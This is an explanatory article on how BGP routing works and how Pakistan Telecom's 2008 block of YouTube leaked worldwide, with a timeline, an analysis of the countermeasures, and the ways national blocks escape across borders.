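# Pakistan's 2008 YouTube hijack and national Internet blocks that spill across borders

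## How does Internet traffic find its destination?

A government can block a website by ordering the country's telecommunications companies to interfere with routing, the process that determines which networks carry data to which addresses. The companies can, for example, announce a false route to the site's addresses and discard the traffic that follows it. But networks share routes across borders, so the false route can spread to networks outside the government's authority. On 24 February 2008, a false route that Pakistan Telecom announced to block YouTube inside Pakistan spread in this way and made the site unreachable for much of the world for up to two hours. Similar blocks have leaked across borders since, most recently when India blocked Telegram in June 2026.

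### Addresses and prefixes

Computers on the Internet reach one another by IP address. In IPv4, the version involved in the 2008 hijack, an address is a number of 32 binary digits, usually written as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 208.65.153.238. When someone types a site's name, the computer looks up its address in a directory called the Domain Name System. Routers, the machines that pass data from link to link, then use only the destination address to forward the data.

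Routers store routes to prefixes, which are blocks of consecutive addresses that share their leading binary digits, rather than a route for every address. A prefix is written with a slash followed by the number of shared digits, so a larger number means a smaller block. A prefix of length *n* holds 2^(32−*n*) addresses. A /22 leaves ten digits free and holds 2^10, or 1,024, addresses. A /24 holds 256, a /25 holds 128, and a /32 is a single address.

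In 2008, YouTube announced the prefix 208.65.152.0/22, which covers the addresses from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. It contains four /24s. One of them, 208.65.153.0/24, covers every address that begins with 208.65.153 and splits into two /25s, one for addresses ending in 0 to 127 and the other for those ending in 128 to 255.

### How a route spreads

The Internet consists of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network or group of networks under one operator with its own routing policy and number; Pakistan Telecom is AS17557. The Internet has no central map, so ASes use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual survey from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted about 77,900 ASes in January 2026, about 11,400 of which carried traffic for others.

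The network that holds a prefix, called the origin, announces it by sending its neighbours a message with the prefix and an AS path, which at first lists only the origin. A neighbour that adopts the route adds its own number to the front of the path and sends the message to its own neighbours, and those that adopt it do the same. Rekhter, Li and Hares (2006), in the standard, *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)*, assume that a network passes on only the routes it uses itself. When the origin withdraws the prefix, the withdrawal spreads in the same way, and each network falls back on its next-best stored route. Huston (2025), in *A Day in the Life of BGP*, calls this a flooding protocol, in which every network should end up with much the same list of reachable destinations but its own paths to them.

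Commercial ties between networks determine how far a route announcement spreads. A customer pays a transit provider to carry its traffic to and from the whole Internet, so the provider announces the customer's routes to every network it connects with. Two peers exchange only their own and their customers' traffic, so they announce only their own and their customers' routes to each other. A route announced by a paying customer can therefore spread furthest, even if it is false.

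### How a router chooses

A router often has several routes that contain a packet's destination, and it follows the one with the longest prefix. *Cloudflare 1.1.1.1 incident on June 27, 2024*, by Herdes, Zhang and Ryan, gives the example of the address 1.1.1.1 and three prefixes that contain it: a /24, a /29 and a /32. A router that holds routes to all three uses the /32. No other property of the routes affects this choice, so a router prefers a /24 route through ten networks to a /22 route to a neighboring network. The router keeps the less specific route and uses it again as soon as the more specific one disappears.

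Operators often announce more-specific routes, which cover a smaller block of addresses inside a larger one, to steer traffic over one link instead of another. APNIC counted 544,000 of them among the roughly 1,050,000 IPv4 prefixes in the routing table in January 2026. A new more-specific route is therefore not by itself a sign that anything is wrong.

When two routes cover exactly the same block of addresses, prefix length can't decide between them, so the router first compares a value called local preference, which the standard leaves each operator to set. Operators usually prefer routes from customers, who pay them for the traffic, then routes from peers, then routes from providers, whom they must pay. LibreTexts' *Border Gateway Protocol BGP*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a network that has an arrangement with one carrier but not another. The network's operator will not want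 its traffic to go through the second carrier, even if that route is technically cheaper. If the routes have equal preference, the router chooses the one with the shorter AS path, meaning the one that lists fewer networks. If the paths are equally long, it works through a list of technical tie-breakers that ends with the identifying numbers of the neighbouring routers.

### A false route in a network of six

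Suppose an Internet of six ASes. Site runs a video service on a /22 and buys transit from North. Telecom, a national operator, buys transit from South. North and South are peers. Alder and Birch are companies that serve home users. Alder buys transit only from North, while Birch buys it from both North and South. As long as only Site announces the /22, all traffic for the service reaches Site.

Telecom now announces the same /22 as if it were its own. The true and false routes have the same prefix length, so which one a network uses depends on where that network is on the Internet. Later, Telecom withdraws the /22 and announces a single /24 inside it.

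| Network | Where its traffic goes with the false /22 | Where traffic for the 256 addresses goes with the false /24 |
|---|---|---|
| South | To Telecom: a customer's route outranks a peer's | To Telecom |
| North | To Site: a customer's route outranks a peer's | To Telecom, through South |
| Alder | To Site: North passes on only the route it uses | To Telecom, through North and South |
| Birch | To either: both routes come from providers and both paths are two networks long, so a technical tie-breaker decides | To Telecom, through South |

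South would have chosen Telecom's route to the /22 even if its path had been much longer than the alternative, because routers compare preference before path length. The false /24 doesn't have to compete on either, because no other route to that exact block exists. South accepts it from its customer Telecom and passes it to its peer North, which installs it alongside the /22 and passes it to Alder and Birch. Although Site is a paying customer with a direct link to North, North sends traffic for those 256 addresses to Telecom. The other 768 addresses in the /22 still work.

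No router checked whether Telecom held the addresses, and BGP has no means of doing so. *BEAR* (2025), a paper on the analysis of routing incidents, notes that BGP's designers put function and growth ahead of security, and any AS can announce any prefix regardless of who owns it. Operators therefore have to do the checking themselves. *BGP Operations and Security* (Fiebig and Hilliard, 2026), a draft of best practice for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, would require them to verify that the origin has authority over the prefix and that each network on the path may pass the route to the next. Under the IETF's *BGP-4* (2026), a draft revision of the standard, a router applies its import policy first and compares only the routes that remain. The false /24 would have reached none of the others if South had refused it. Operators can now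 check announcements against signed records of who may announce which prefixes.

### Why most networks stop at /24

Site can respond to Telecom's /24 by announcing its own /24, which restores the tie. It can also announce two /25s, which would win at every network that accepted them, but few networks would. *BGP OPSEC* (Durand, 2015), the IETF guidance that the 2026 draft is to replace, records that operators generally neither announce nor accept IPv4 prefixes longer than /24. This is a convention, so any two neighbours can agree to set it aside, and it may change.

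Two tests measured how widely networks accept prefixes longer than /24. In October 2014 Aben, writing for RIPE Labs, checked how many of 98 networks with full routing tables saw test prefixes of different lengths. The /24s appeared at 92% of those networks and the /25s at 14% to 20%, with the higher figure for the /25 that had an entry in a public routing registry. In May 2021 Sediqi, Prehn and Gasser measured actual reachability for *Hyper-Specific Prefixes* (2022). Only 8 of their test network's 180 IPv4 neighbours passed on routes longer than /24. They then probed the test addresses from computers in about 3,000 ASes, and only about 15% of the ASes that could reach the /24 could also reach the /25. The two tests gave similar results although they were seven years apart and used different methods.

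The limit exists because each extra route takes up expensive router memory. Searching a table of a million entries by repeatedly halving it takes about twenty steps, too many for a fast router to take for each packet. Such routers instead use a special memory that searches all its entries in one cycle, and APNIC ranks it among their most expensive components. A network that splits its block into smaller ones gains finer control, but every other network that carries the full table pays for the extra entries. In *"Tactical" /24 announcements* (2021), a thread on the NANOG mailing list for North American operators, one participant asked whether networks should announce all their space as /24s so that no hijacker could win traffic with a more specific route. Another had calculated that this would produce about 8.5 million routes, ten times the size of the table at the time. If the limit were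 loosened and everyone split their space into /28s, there would be 232 million routes, according to a rough calculation in the comments on Aben's article.

Under this convention, a holder that announces a /24 can still lose some traffic to a rival announcing the same block, but the rival cannot easily take all of it by announcing a smaller one. If the holder announces only a /22, anyone can draw traffic away by announcing one of the four /24s inside it. The holder's best reply is to announce a /25, which reaches few networks.

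Not all networks keep to the limit on prefix length. In *Current Options for Securing Global Routing*, Fiebig (2026) describes operators who accept longer prefixes from their own customers, and advises them to mark these routes so that they are not passed on to other networks. In June 2024 the Brazilian operator Eletronet announced 1.1.1.1/32, a prefix covering only one address, which the American company Cloudflare uses for its public name-lookup service. Herdes and colleagues report that several networks used the route, including a very large transit provider.

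### Hijacks and leaks

A BGP hijack occurs when a network announces a prefix it has no right to, whether by design or by mistake. In *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks*, Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016) define a route leak as the spread of announcements "beyond their intended scope". Business relations between networks usually set that scope. People use both terms more loosely than this. In *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, Madory (2023) observes that "hijack" tends to suggest malice and "leak" an accident, that some incidents contain both, and that experts disagree about where to draw the line. He prefers to distinguish incidents by whether the route's origin or its path is false.

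A route can leak without being hijacked, in which case the announcement still names the true origin. In the most common form, a customer learns a route from one provider and passes it to another. The second provider prefers the route because it comes from a customer, so traffic detours through the customer's network, which may be too small to carry it. In June 2024, a hijack and a leak affected Cloudflare within a minute of each other. Eletronet hijacked a /32 by announcing it with a false origin. Another Brazilian network, Nova Rede, then leaked Cloudflare's genuine /24 to an upstream provider that should never have received it from Nova Rede. An origin check can reject the hijacked /32 but not the leaked /24.

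A leaked block is usually both a hijack and a leak. The national operator deliberately announces addresses that are not its own to capture traffic at home, and the announcement then unintentionally spreads abroad. Madory describes the blocks of Twitter in Myanmar in 2021 and in Russia in 2022 this way. None of the six types of leak that Sriram and colleagues list fits exactly. The closest is Type 6, in which a network announces internal more-specific routes to a neighbour that fails to filter them, but they describe this as a brief technical failure involving the network's own prefixes. In a leaked block, the addresses belong to someone else, and the route stays up until somebody notices.

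### What route collectors record

Much of the public evidence about such incidents comes from route collectors. The two main services are RouteViews, at the University of Oregon, and the Routing Information Service (RIS) of RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. Their collectors connect to volunteer networks, receive the routes the operators choose to share, and archive each route with its time, prefix and AS path. Investigators can use these archives to establish which AS originated a false route, when, and which provider passed it on.

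RIS and RouteViews collect routes from only some networks, so a share of their feeds is a poor estimate of a share of the Internet. *Bias in Internet Measurement Platforms* (2023) reports that just over 500 networks feed RIS and just over 300 feed RouteViews, or about one in a hundred of all ASes even if none fed both. According to *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (2024), only 32% of the feeds in May 2023 covered roughly the whole routing table, and the feeds cluster in large, central networks. As *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) points out, a collector can record only routes that reach the networks feeding it. In the 2021 test by Sediqi and colleagues, the collectors revealed only about 14% of the ASes that the researchers found for their /24.

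The number of networks a routing incident reaches is a poor measure of how many people it affects. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a study of the 2008 incident, warns that its data cannot show how many sites had their YouTube traffic diverted. Cloudflare could say more about the June 2024 disruption of its 1.1.1.1 DNS service because it could count its own traffic. Over 300 networks in 70 countries lost the service, but fewer than 1% of users in Britain and Germany were affected.

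The archives also document national blocks that leaked far better than those that did not. A false route that stays inside its own country appears in them only if a domestic network happens to send its routes to a collector.

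## What happened to YouTube on 24 February 2008?

On Friday 22 February 2008 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the telecoms regulator, ordered Internet service providers to block YouTube. Users in Pakistan had lost the site by Saturday. Late on Sunday evening Pakistan Telecom sent a false route for YouTube to PCCW, the Hong Kong carrier from which it bought transit, and PCCW passed the route on to the rest of the Internet.

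### The order

The order was a letter from the PTA's Deputy Director of Enforcement, according to *Internet Routing Insecurity* (McPherson, 2008). It listed the web address of one YouTube video and three IP addresses, as Zuckerman (2008) reports in *How a Pakistani ISP briefly shut down YouTube*. These were 208.65.153.238, 208.65.153.251 and 208.65.153.253, the three addresses that the Domain Name System returned for youtube.com. The order went to 70 providers and applied until further notice, according to JURIST's *Pakistan blocks YouTube over ‘blasphemous’ content* (2008).

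The order covered one video and three IP addresses. Blocking the addresses cut off all of YouTube, so users lost the whole site if their provider's equipment could not block the video alone. Global Voices' *Pakistan partial block of YouTube* (2008) relays Pakistani bloggers' report that customers of TransWorld, one of the country's two links to the outside world, lost only the video. TransWorld could filter by web address, but Pakistan Telecom's exchange could filter only by IP address, so the providers that depended on it lost all of YouTube. A PTA official gave the same explanation to Spencer (2008), in *How a System Error in Pakistan Shut YouTube*.

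Filtering by web address takes a lot of processing because a provider has to look inside each packet. Zuckerman points out that it is also easy to evade, since a slightly different form of the address leads to the same video. Blocking by IP address adds almost no work because routers already read every packet's destination address.

Officials said the video promoted a forthcoming film by Geert Wilders, a Dutch politician hostile to Islam. They feared a repeat of the deadly 2006 riots over Danish cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) explained in a press release, *PTA's Directive to block Internet Website*, that the decision followed a meeting of officials from several ministries, including those for the interior and religious affairs. In the release, the PTA also promised to block the site without affecting anyone unconnected with the offending material.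 Dawn's *Bid to block YouTube caused breakdown* (2008) dates the release to Monday 25 February, the day after the block spread abroad.

Some Pakistanis suspected another motive. Dawn noted that YouTube also carried clips of anti-government protests and of alleged rigging in the previous week's election. Shahzad Ahmed, a civil-rights activist, told Spencer that the government had been looking for a reason to block the site. He asked why Wikipedia, which reproduced the Danish cartoons, was still available. A PTA official rejected the accusation. The order singled out one video, which partly supports the official account, but most providers carried it out in a way that also blocked the political clips.

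### Three addresses ordered, 256 taken

Pakistan Telecom installed a route for all 256 addresses in 208.65.153.0/24, although the PTA's order listed only three of them.

Pakistan Telecom could have blocked the three addresses exactly with three /32 routes. The smallest single prefix that contains all three is a /27, which has 32 addresses, because their final numbers (238, 251 and 253) share their first three binary digits (111) and differ at the fourth. Any of these routes would have made YouTube unreachable inside Pakistan, but the choice greatly affected how far the route spread once it leaked. Pakistan Telecom announced a /24, the longest prefix that most networks accept, so a leaked /27 or /32 would probably have reached far fewer of them.

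Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008) report in *The Day the YouTube Died* that the captured /24 held YouTube's web servers and all of its name servers, the machines that answer Domain Name System queries for the site. The three worked for Renesys, an American company that monitored Internet routing. Computers on the affected networks could not reach the name servers, so YouTube could not move its users to new addresses simply by publishing them. Lockhart (2008) reports in *YouTube IP Hijacking*, a message sent to the NANOG mailing list an hour after the event, that YouTube later added a name server in a different prefix.

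Contemporary accounts disagree about what Pakistan Telecom did with the traffic it captured. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a blog post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, suggests that the company gave its own machines YouTube's addresses to show visitors a notice of the ban. Brown and colleagues believe it used a null route, an instruction to discard the traffic. A null route fits the evidence better, because people who tried the site in Islamabad that Sunday saw a generic error message, as InternetNews reported in *Worldwide YouTube Outage Traced to Pakistan* (2008). Neither method would have affected users abroad if the route had stayed inside Pakistan Telecom's network, but a fault in the company's routing configuration exported it to PCCW.

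### How the route spread

The route leaked at 23:47 in Pakistan, which was 02:47 on Monday in Hong Kong. YouTube was announcing five prefixes at the time, and only 208.65.152.0/22 covered its web servers. The false /24 therefore had no competing route of equal length anywhere.

The best record of the next two hours comes from Renesys, which received routes from 170 networks. Renesys published its first account within hours, and it survives in CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*. The table follows the Renesys timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

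| Time (UTC) | What Renesys observed |
|---|---|
| 18:47:45 | The false /24 appears in Asia with the AS path 3491 17557 (PCCW, then Pakistan Telecom) |
| 18:48:00 | 9 networks carry it, including several large trans-Pacific carriers |
| 18:48:30 | 47 networks carry it |
| 18:49:00 | 93 networks carry it |
| 18:49:30 | 97 networks carry it, the highest number reached |
| 20:07:25 | YouTube announces the same /24 |
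| 20:08:30 | About 40 networks have dropped the false route |
| 20:18:43 | YouTube's two /25s appear |
| 20:19:37 | Another 25 networks prefer the /25s |
| 20:28:12 | YouTube's peers begin to see its /24 |
| 20:50:59 | The false route's path lengthens to 3491 17557 17557 |
| 20:59:39 | PCCW withdraws the false route |

The false route reached its greatest extent 105 seconds after it first appeared. RIPE NCC's collectors similarly recorded it at its widest within two minutes of 18:47. Renesys considered this a normal speed for a new route. BGP spread the false announcement as efficiently as it would a true one, so no one had time to intervene before it had spread.

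The timeline has no entries for the next 78 minutes. McCullagh (2008) says in *How Pakistan knocked YouTube offline*, a CNET news report, that YouTube took countermeasures within minutes, but both RIPE NCC and Renesys put its first routing announcement in response about 80 minutes after the hijack began. MIT's *How YouTube was “Hijacked”* (2009), a teaching note, offers a possible reason for the delay. Requests from YouTube's worldwide audience were now going to Pakistan and probably overloaded the links to Pakistan Telecom. Diagnostic packets may have been lost in the congestion before they got far enough to show where the traffic was going. The logs of routing announcements seem to have given the first clear sign, because they showed a new network originating YouTube's addresses.

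### Why YouTube's /24 won back only some networks

At 20:07 YouTube announced 208.65.153.0/24 itself. The two routes were now equally specific, so each network chose between them by commercial preference and path length. Huston (2008) writes in *Tubular Routing* that networks close to YouTube returned to the true route, while those close to PCCW stayed with the false one. About 40 of the 97 networks in Renesys's data switched to YouTube's route within about a minute.

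Engineers later argued over whether YouTube's transit providers had hindered the recovery. Many providers accept only the prefixes that a customer has registered with them in advance, so a provider that expected a /22 from YouTube might have refused an announcement of a /24. David Ulevitch, who ran the name-lookup service OpenDNS, believed that this had happened. In the NANOG thread *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, Ulevitch (2008) wrote that, from what he could see, YouTube's peers seemed to have accepted the announcement but none of its transit providers had. He recommended that customers ask their providers for looser filters that would let them split their prefixes in an emergency.

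McPherson (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, replied that two ordinary route-selection rules, preferring customers' routes and preferring shorter paths, explained what Ulevitch had seen. This explains well why distant networks kept the false route, but it works less well for YouTube's own providers. YouTube was their directly connected customer, so both rules favoured its /24, and a provider that had accepted that route should have used it immediately.

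The timing in Renesys's data is stronger evidence against Ulevitch's account. Several major carriers dropped the false route within five seconds of YouTube's announcement to its transit providers, while YouTube's peers started to see the /24 only 21 minutes later. That is the reverse of the order Ulevitch described. RIPE NCC also found YouTube's /24 at 105 of the networks that feed data to its collectors, compared with 112 for the /22. Some of YouTube's transit providers may have filtered the /24, but it probably would not have spread so widely if all of them had.

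McPherson objected more broadly that loosening providers' filters to let victims announce smaller prefixes, as Ulevitch proposed, would let hijackers do the same, down to single addresses, and would make the routing table much larger. He wanted providers to reject false routes from customers and from one another. He argued that if YouTube's providers had rejected the /24 that reached them through their peers, their customers would not have lost the site at all.

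### Why the /25s reached so few networks

Eleven minutes after announcing its /24, YouTube announced two more-specific routes, 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25. Any router that accepted them would send the traffic to YouTube. All three of the website's addresses end in numbers above 127, so the second /25 alone could have restored the site on networks that accepted it.

Few networks accepted it. RIPE NCC's counts for YouTube's three overlapping prefixes show how sharply visibility fell beyond /24.

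| YouTube's prefix | Collector peers that saw it | Share of those that saw the /22 |
|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 | 112 | 100% |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | 105 | 94% |
| 208.65.153.128/25 | 21 | 19% |

The 19% is close to what Aben measured for /25s in his test six years later. RIPE NCC took these counts when the hijack was almost over, according to the technical version of its study. They show how far YouTube's /24 could spread with little or no competition, but not how many networks preferred it while Pakistan Telecom was still announcing its own /24.

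Sources disagree on whether the /25s were useless or modestly helpful. Lockhart thought they had hardly spread, and Huston called them ineffective. Renesys, however, saw another 25 networks adopt them within a minute. Together with the 40 or so that had already switched, this suggests that about two-thirds of the 97 affected networks had a working route by 20:20. The /25s may also have helped some networks that never received them, because each router looks up the destination afresh. A packet sent along the false /24 could still reach YouTube if it passed through a carrier that had the /25.

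In *YouTube (Prefix) Hijacking*, a RIPE NCC presentation, Refice concluded that victims can reduce the damage, but not end it, by announcing the hijacked prefix themselves. Announcing /25s does not help much, he found, and the quickest remedy is to work with one's transit providers. YouTube could compete with the false route, but only Pakistan Telecom and PCCW could remove it.

### PCCW withdraws the route

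Phone calls to PCCW brought the hijack to an end. A PCCW employee told McCullagh that network operators around the world began calling as soon as the false route appeared. YouTube and Pakistan Telecom called too. "I don't think they understood what was going on," the employee said of Pakistan Telecom. PCCW has never explained why it then took two hours to act. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, noted that thin weekend staffing had slowed the response to an earlier Internet hijacking, the 2005 theft of the domain name of Panix, a New York provider.

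At 20:51 the false route's AS path grew from "3491 17557" to "3491 17557 17557". Operators often repeat their own number in a path (prepending) to make a backup link look longer and keep traffic off it. Lockhart guessed that PCCW had shut its main link to Pakistan Telecom, or filtered the route there, and that the route was still arriving over a second, prepended link. RIPE NCC's data support his guess, because the extra 17557 appeared on all the prefixes that Pakistan Telecom announced through PCCW. An attempt to weaken only the false /24 should not have changed the other routes.

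Whatever the cause, lengthening the false path broke many ties in YouTube's favour. RIPE NCC recorded an example at its own network, AS3333, which had been reaching the /24 through AS12859, PCCW and Pakistan Telecom. The route through AS3356, AS3549 and YouTube's own AS36561 also listed three networks, so neither path was shorter, and the false route had prevailed. The extra 17557 lengthened the false path to four entries, and within about a minute, at 20:52, AS3333 switched to YouTube's route. The deciding comparison may have taken place at AS3333 or at AS3356, the next network on the path to YouTube.

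The longer path made no difference to networks that preferred PCCW's route for commercial reasons, so for them the hijack lasted until PCCW withdrew the route. Renesys saw the withdrawal at 20:59:39. RIPE NCC dates it to 21:01, probably because the withdrawal took a minute or two to reach all its collectors. Refice reports that service was back to normal at 21:03.

Accounts differ on what PCCW did at this point. Renesys and Huston wrote that PCCW disconnected Pakistan Telecom, and Zuckerman wrote that PCCW removed the company from the Internet. McCullagh wrote that Pakistan Telecom itself finally stopped the broadcast. According to RIPE NCC, PCCW withdrew all the prefixes that Pakistan Telecom originated but kept announcing those of other Pakistani networks that reached it through Pakistan Telecom. This version is the most credible, because a complete disconnection would also have removed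 those other networks' routes from RIPE NCC's records.

Pakistan Telecom carried most of the country's international traffic, and a full disconnection would have cut the path through PCCW for every network behind it. The narrower withdrawal spared those networks, but it was still much broader than necessary because it removed Pakistan Telecom's legitimate prefixes along with the one false route. Pakistan Telecom had other international providers, so even its own customers may have kept some service.

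### How many people lost YouTube, and for how long?

Renesys estimated that the false route had reached a bit more than two-thirds of "the Internet", and cautioned that its spread was hard to describe exactly. The estimate concerned networks, most of them large carriers, but news reports commonly said that two-thirds of the world's Internet users lost YouTube. ABC News' *Pakistan causes YouTube outage for two-thirds of world*, which carried an Associated Press report, gave the figure as two-thirds of the global Internet population.

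Even if the estimate refers only to networks, it is unclear how Renesys calculated it. Of the 170 networks that Renesys observed, 97 (57%) carried the false route. Renesys may have given more weight to the biggest carriers, but it did not publish a calculation. RIPE NCC declined to make a similar estimate from its own route data. A network that never received the false /24 could also lose access to YouTube if it sent its traffic through a provider that had received it.

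The most direct evidence about users comes from Keynote Systems, a company that tried to load major websites every 15 minutes from computers in 35 cities in Europe, Asia and the Americas. According to *Pakistan move knocked out YouTube* (2008), a CNN report, Keynote found YouTube completely inaccessible from 18:48 to 20:51 UTC. This suggests that the outage was close to global at its peak, at least in large cities. Some 65 networks had switched to YouTube's own announcements by 20:20, but Keynote still found no access, which suggests that the announcements helped users less than the number of networks implies. The outage in Keynote's data ended in the same minute that the false path lengthened, so the longer path may have helped more people than either of YouTube's countermeasures. Keynote's sample was too small to settle whether it did.

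Estimates of the duration depend on where the observer stood:

| Source | Duration |
|---|---|
| *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* | About an hour |
| YouTube's statement | About two hours |
| Keynote, from 35 cities | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Renesys, by network | 30 minutes to a little over two hours |
| Refice | 2 hours 16 minutes |

Renesys's lower figure of 30 minutes is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, which shows no network recovering until YouTube's announcement, almost 80 minutes after the hijack began. Some operators may have blocked the false route by hand before then. The upper figures agree well. Renesys told the Associated Press that the outages were worst in Asia, where they lasted up to two hours. This is consistent with the false route entering the Internet through Hong Kong.

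It is safe to conclude that a large majority of the biggest networks carried the false route and that many of their users lost YouTube for between 80 minutes and a little over two hours. No one can calculate how many people that was. But Pakistan, whose regulator had ordered the block, had only 3 to 5 million Internet users at the time, according to its providers' association, so nearly everyone affected on Sunday night lived in other countries.

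### Was it deliberate?

Engineers suspected an accident while the hijack was still going on. At 20:58 UTC, Ferguson (2008) sent the NANOG list a message, *YouTube IP Hijacking*, that quoted a colleague who blamed "probably stressed" staff at Pakistan Telecom and connected the incident to news of the Pakistani ban. But one commenter quoted by Zuckerman was almost certain that Pakistan had hijacked the site to make a political statement.

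Pakistan Telecom created the false route on purpose, but the evidence suggests that it spread abroad by accident. A deliberate attacker would have had little reason to telephone PCCW in confusion, or to draw a flood of requests from around the world onto its own links. The PTA's order covered only Pakistan and gave Pakistan Telecom no reason to announce anything abroad. Huston attributed the event to incompetence, and McPherson seriously doubted that the company meant to affect anyone outside Pakistan.

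### What the parties said

YouTube said on Monday that "erroneous Internet Protocols" had misrouted its traffic for about two hours and that the source was a network in Pakistan. It promised to work with others to prevent this from happening again. PCCW did not respond to Spencer, and its American spokesman declined to give McCullagh any details.

Pakistani officials disagreed about the cause. One, who spoke to InternetNews anonymously, conceded that the domestic block might have accidentally affected YouTube worldwide. The PTA's spokeswoman, Nabiha Mahmood, said the regulator was not responsible for "technical hitches" elsewhere and that it was not clear how they had occurred, as AP reported in *Pakistan lifts YouTube restrictions* (2008). The head of the PTA, Shahzada Alam Malik, attributed YouTube's wider problems to a malfunction elsewhere. "We are not hackers," he said, a remark Brown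 and colleagues later quoted to network operators. The PTA was correct in a narrow sense, because its letter had not told anyone to use BGP, but it had ordered dozens of companies to interfere with a foreign service at once and left the method to them.

On Tuesday 26 February, the PTA told providers to restore access (JURIST, *Pakistan lifts YouTube ban over ‘blasphemous’ content*, 2008). The PTA said YouTube had removed the video at its request. YouTube would not say why, though the video's page now cited a violation of its terms of use. Other clips featuring Wilders stayed on the site, and Pakistanis could watch them again.

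## How does a block meant for one country get out?

A provider can carry out a blocking order in at least five ways, two of which create a false route inside its network. The false route harms people abroad only if the provider exports it, an upstream transit provider accepts it and passes it on, and distant routers select it over the true one.

### The methods and their costs

A packet filter, which engineers call an access control list, is a set of rules that a router applies to each packet, such as discarding anything addressed to 208.65.153.238. A null route has the same effect, but the instruction is in the routing table. Engineers can enter a null route by hand on every router, or enter it once and have BGP distribute it to the rest, because large networks use BGP internally as well as with their neighbours.

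The provider can instead alter its name servers to return a false address for the site, or no address at all. It can also filter by web address, as TransWorld reportedly did in 2008. McPherson compared the work involved in the first three methods in March 2008, and the table adds the other two.

| Method | Work for the provider | What it blocks | Can an error spread a false route? |
|---|---|---|---|
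| Packet filter | Edit the rules on every router interface | Chosen addresses, or only some kinds of traffic to them | No |
| Null route entered by hand | Add a route to every router | Everything at the chosen addresses | Yes, if routers copy hand-entered routes into BGP |
| Null route spread by BGP | Announce one route inside the network | Everything at the chosen addresses | Yes, if a border router exports it |
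| Name-server filtering | Change a few servers | A whole domain, including its email | No |
| Filtering by web address | Run equipment that reads inside the traffic | A single page or video | No |

The last column covers only false routes. Packet filters and altered name servers can still affect people abroad whose traffic or queries pass through the country.

Filtering by web address is the most precise method, but encryption has made it harder to use. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, explain that HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, hides the web address from equipment along the way. The provider must then filter by IP address instead, or pose as the site using a certificate that its customers' devices trust. Packets also often take different paths out and back, so equipment at one exit from the network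 may receive only a site's replies, which do not contain the web address.

Name-server filtering costs little, but users can evade it by switching to another name server. According to the IETF's 2023 survey of censorship techniques, providers in Turkey first blocked Twitter through their name servers in March 2014, but users evaded the block so easily that Twitter became more popular. The providers then blocked Twitter's IP addresses, and eventually they hijacked requests to the foreign name servers of Google and the American carrier Level 3. Encryption and evasion both lead providers to block by address, and two of the three ways to do that use a route.

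Blocking by address can cut off more than the intended target. According to the same survey, China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for three days because of a single repository. Address blocks are also easy to evade. In the mailing-list thread where Lockhart reported YouTube's response, Jim Mercer, who had built Internet providers in Pakistan, called changes to BGP announcements a quick and sure way to hinder access to specific content. He added that the content could soon reappear at other addresses and domain names.

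*Leaked Censorship*, a post by the routing-monitoring company Qrator Labs, describes hand-entered routes, sometimes spread locally by BGP, as the most popular way to block, but gives no figures.

### Why Pakistan Telecom used a route

On the day of the hijack, Steven Bellovin wrote in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* that the obvious way to stop users from reaching an address was an access control list, but that Pakistan Telecom "did it differently".

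McPherson's comparison suggests a reason. Pakistan Telecom carried most of the country's international traffic, so a packet filter would probably have meant editing the rules on a great many interfaces, then editing them all again four days later when the regulator lifted the order. With BGP, the company could start the block with one announcement and end it with one withdrawal.

Engineers disagreed about whether the method was at fault. Huston accepted that a null route inside Pakistan Telecom was "entirely a local matter", but thought the routing system that networks share was the wrong tool for enforcing a local policy. Senki's *YouTube Black Hole* (2008), a post on a network-security site, defended the technique and blamed the industry for failing to teach operators worldwide how to use it.

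Huston has the stronger argument about risk, because no configuration error can turn a packet filter into a route announcement. But null routes use few resources, and providers have kept using them. Brown (2008), in *YouTube Hijacked*, told network operators that such internal blocks were not uncommon for some governments. Whether the blocks stay internal depends largely on whether operators take the precautions that Senki wanted them to learn.

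### The five stages of an escape

A null route has to pass through five stages to cut off users in distant countries. The blocking provider controls the first two and can influence the others.

| Stage | Who controls it | What the blocking provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The false route enters BGP | The blocking provider | Use packet filters, or keep null routes out of BGP |
| The provider exports it | The blocking provider | Tag the route "no-export"; export only prefixes on a list of its own and its customers' |
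| An upstream provider accepts it | The upstream | Block single addresses, since most networks refuse prefixes longer than /24 |
| The upstream passes it on | The upstream | Tag the route "no-export" |
| Distant routers prefer it | Every other network | Avoid prefixes more specific than the site's own |

A break at any of the first three stages keeps the false route inside the provider's network. A break at the fourth prevents most of the damage, but some users abroad still lose the site. Balakrishnan, who wrote the MIT teaching note on the hijack, points out that PCCW and its customers would have lost YouTube once PCCW accepted the false route, even if the route had gone no further.

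#### Entering BGP

McPherson described two ways a null route can end up among a provider's public announcements. In one, an engineer enters it by hand and forgets that the routers copy all hand-entered routes into BGP. That setting is convenient when most such routes lead to the provider's own customers, but it also copies a null route for YouTube. In the other, the engineer puts the route into BGP on purpose, for internal use, and a faulty policy at the network's border lets it out. Outsiders cannot tell which happened at Pakistan Telecom, because both produce the same announcement.

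The first mechanism fits an Iranian leak of July 2018 well. Qrator Labs reported that an Iranian provider had announced three prefixes belonging to the messaging service Telegram, along with routes affecting nine networks, including Iranian, Russian and British ones. A router that exported all its hand-entered routes would produce such a mixture. Qrator Labs offered this explanation as a hypothesis because it could not see the provider's configuration.

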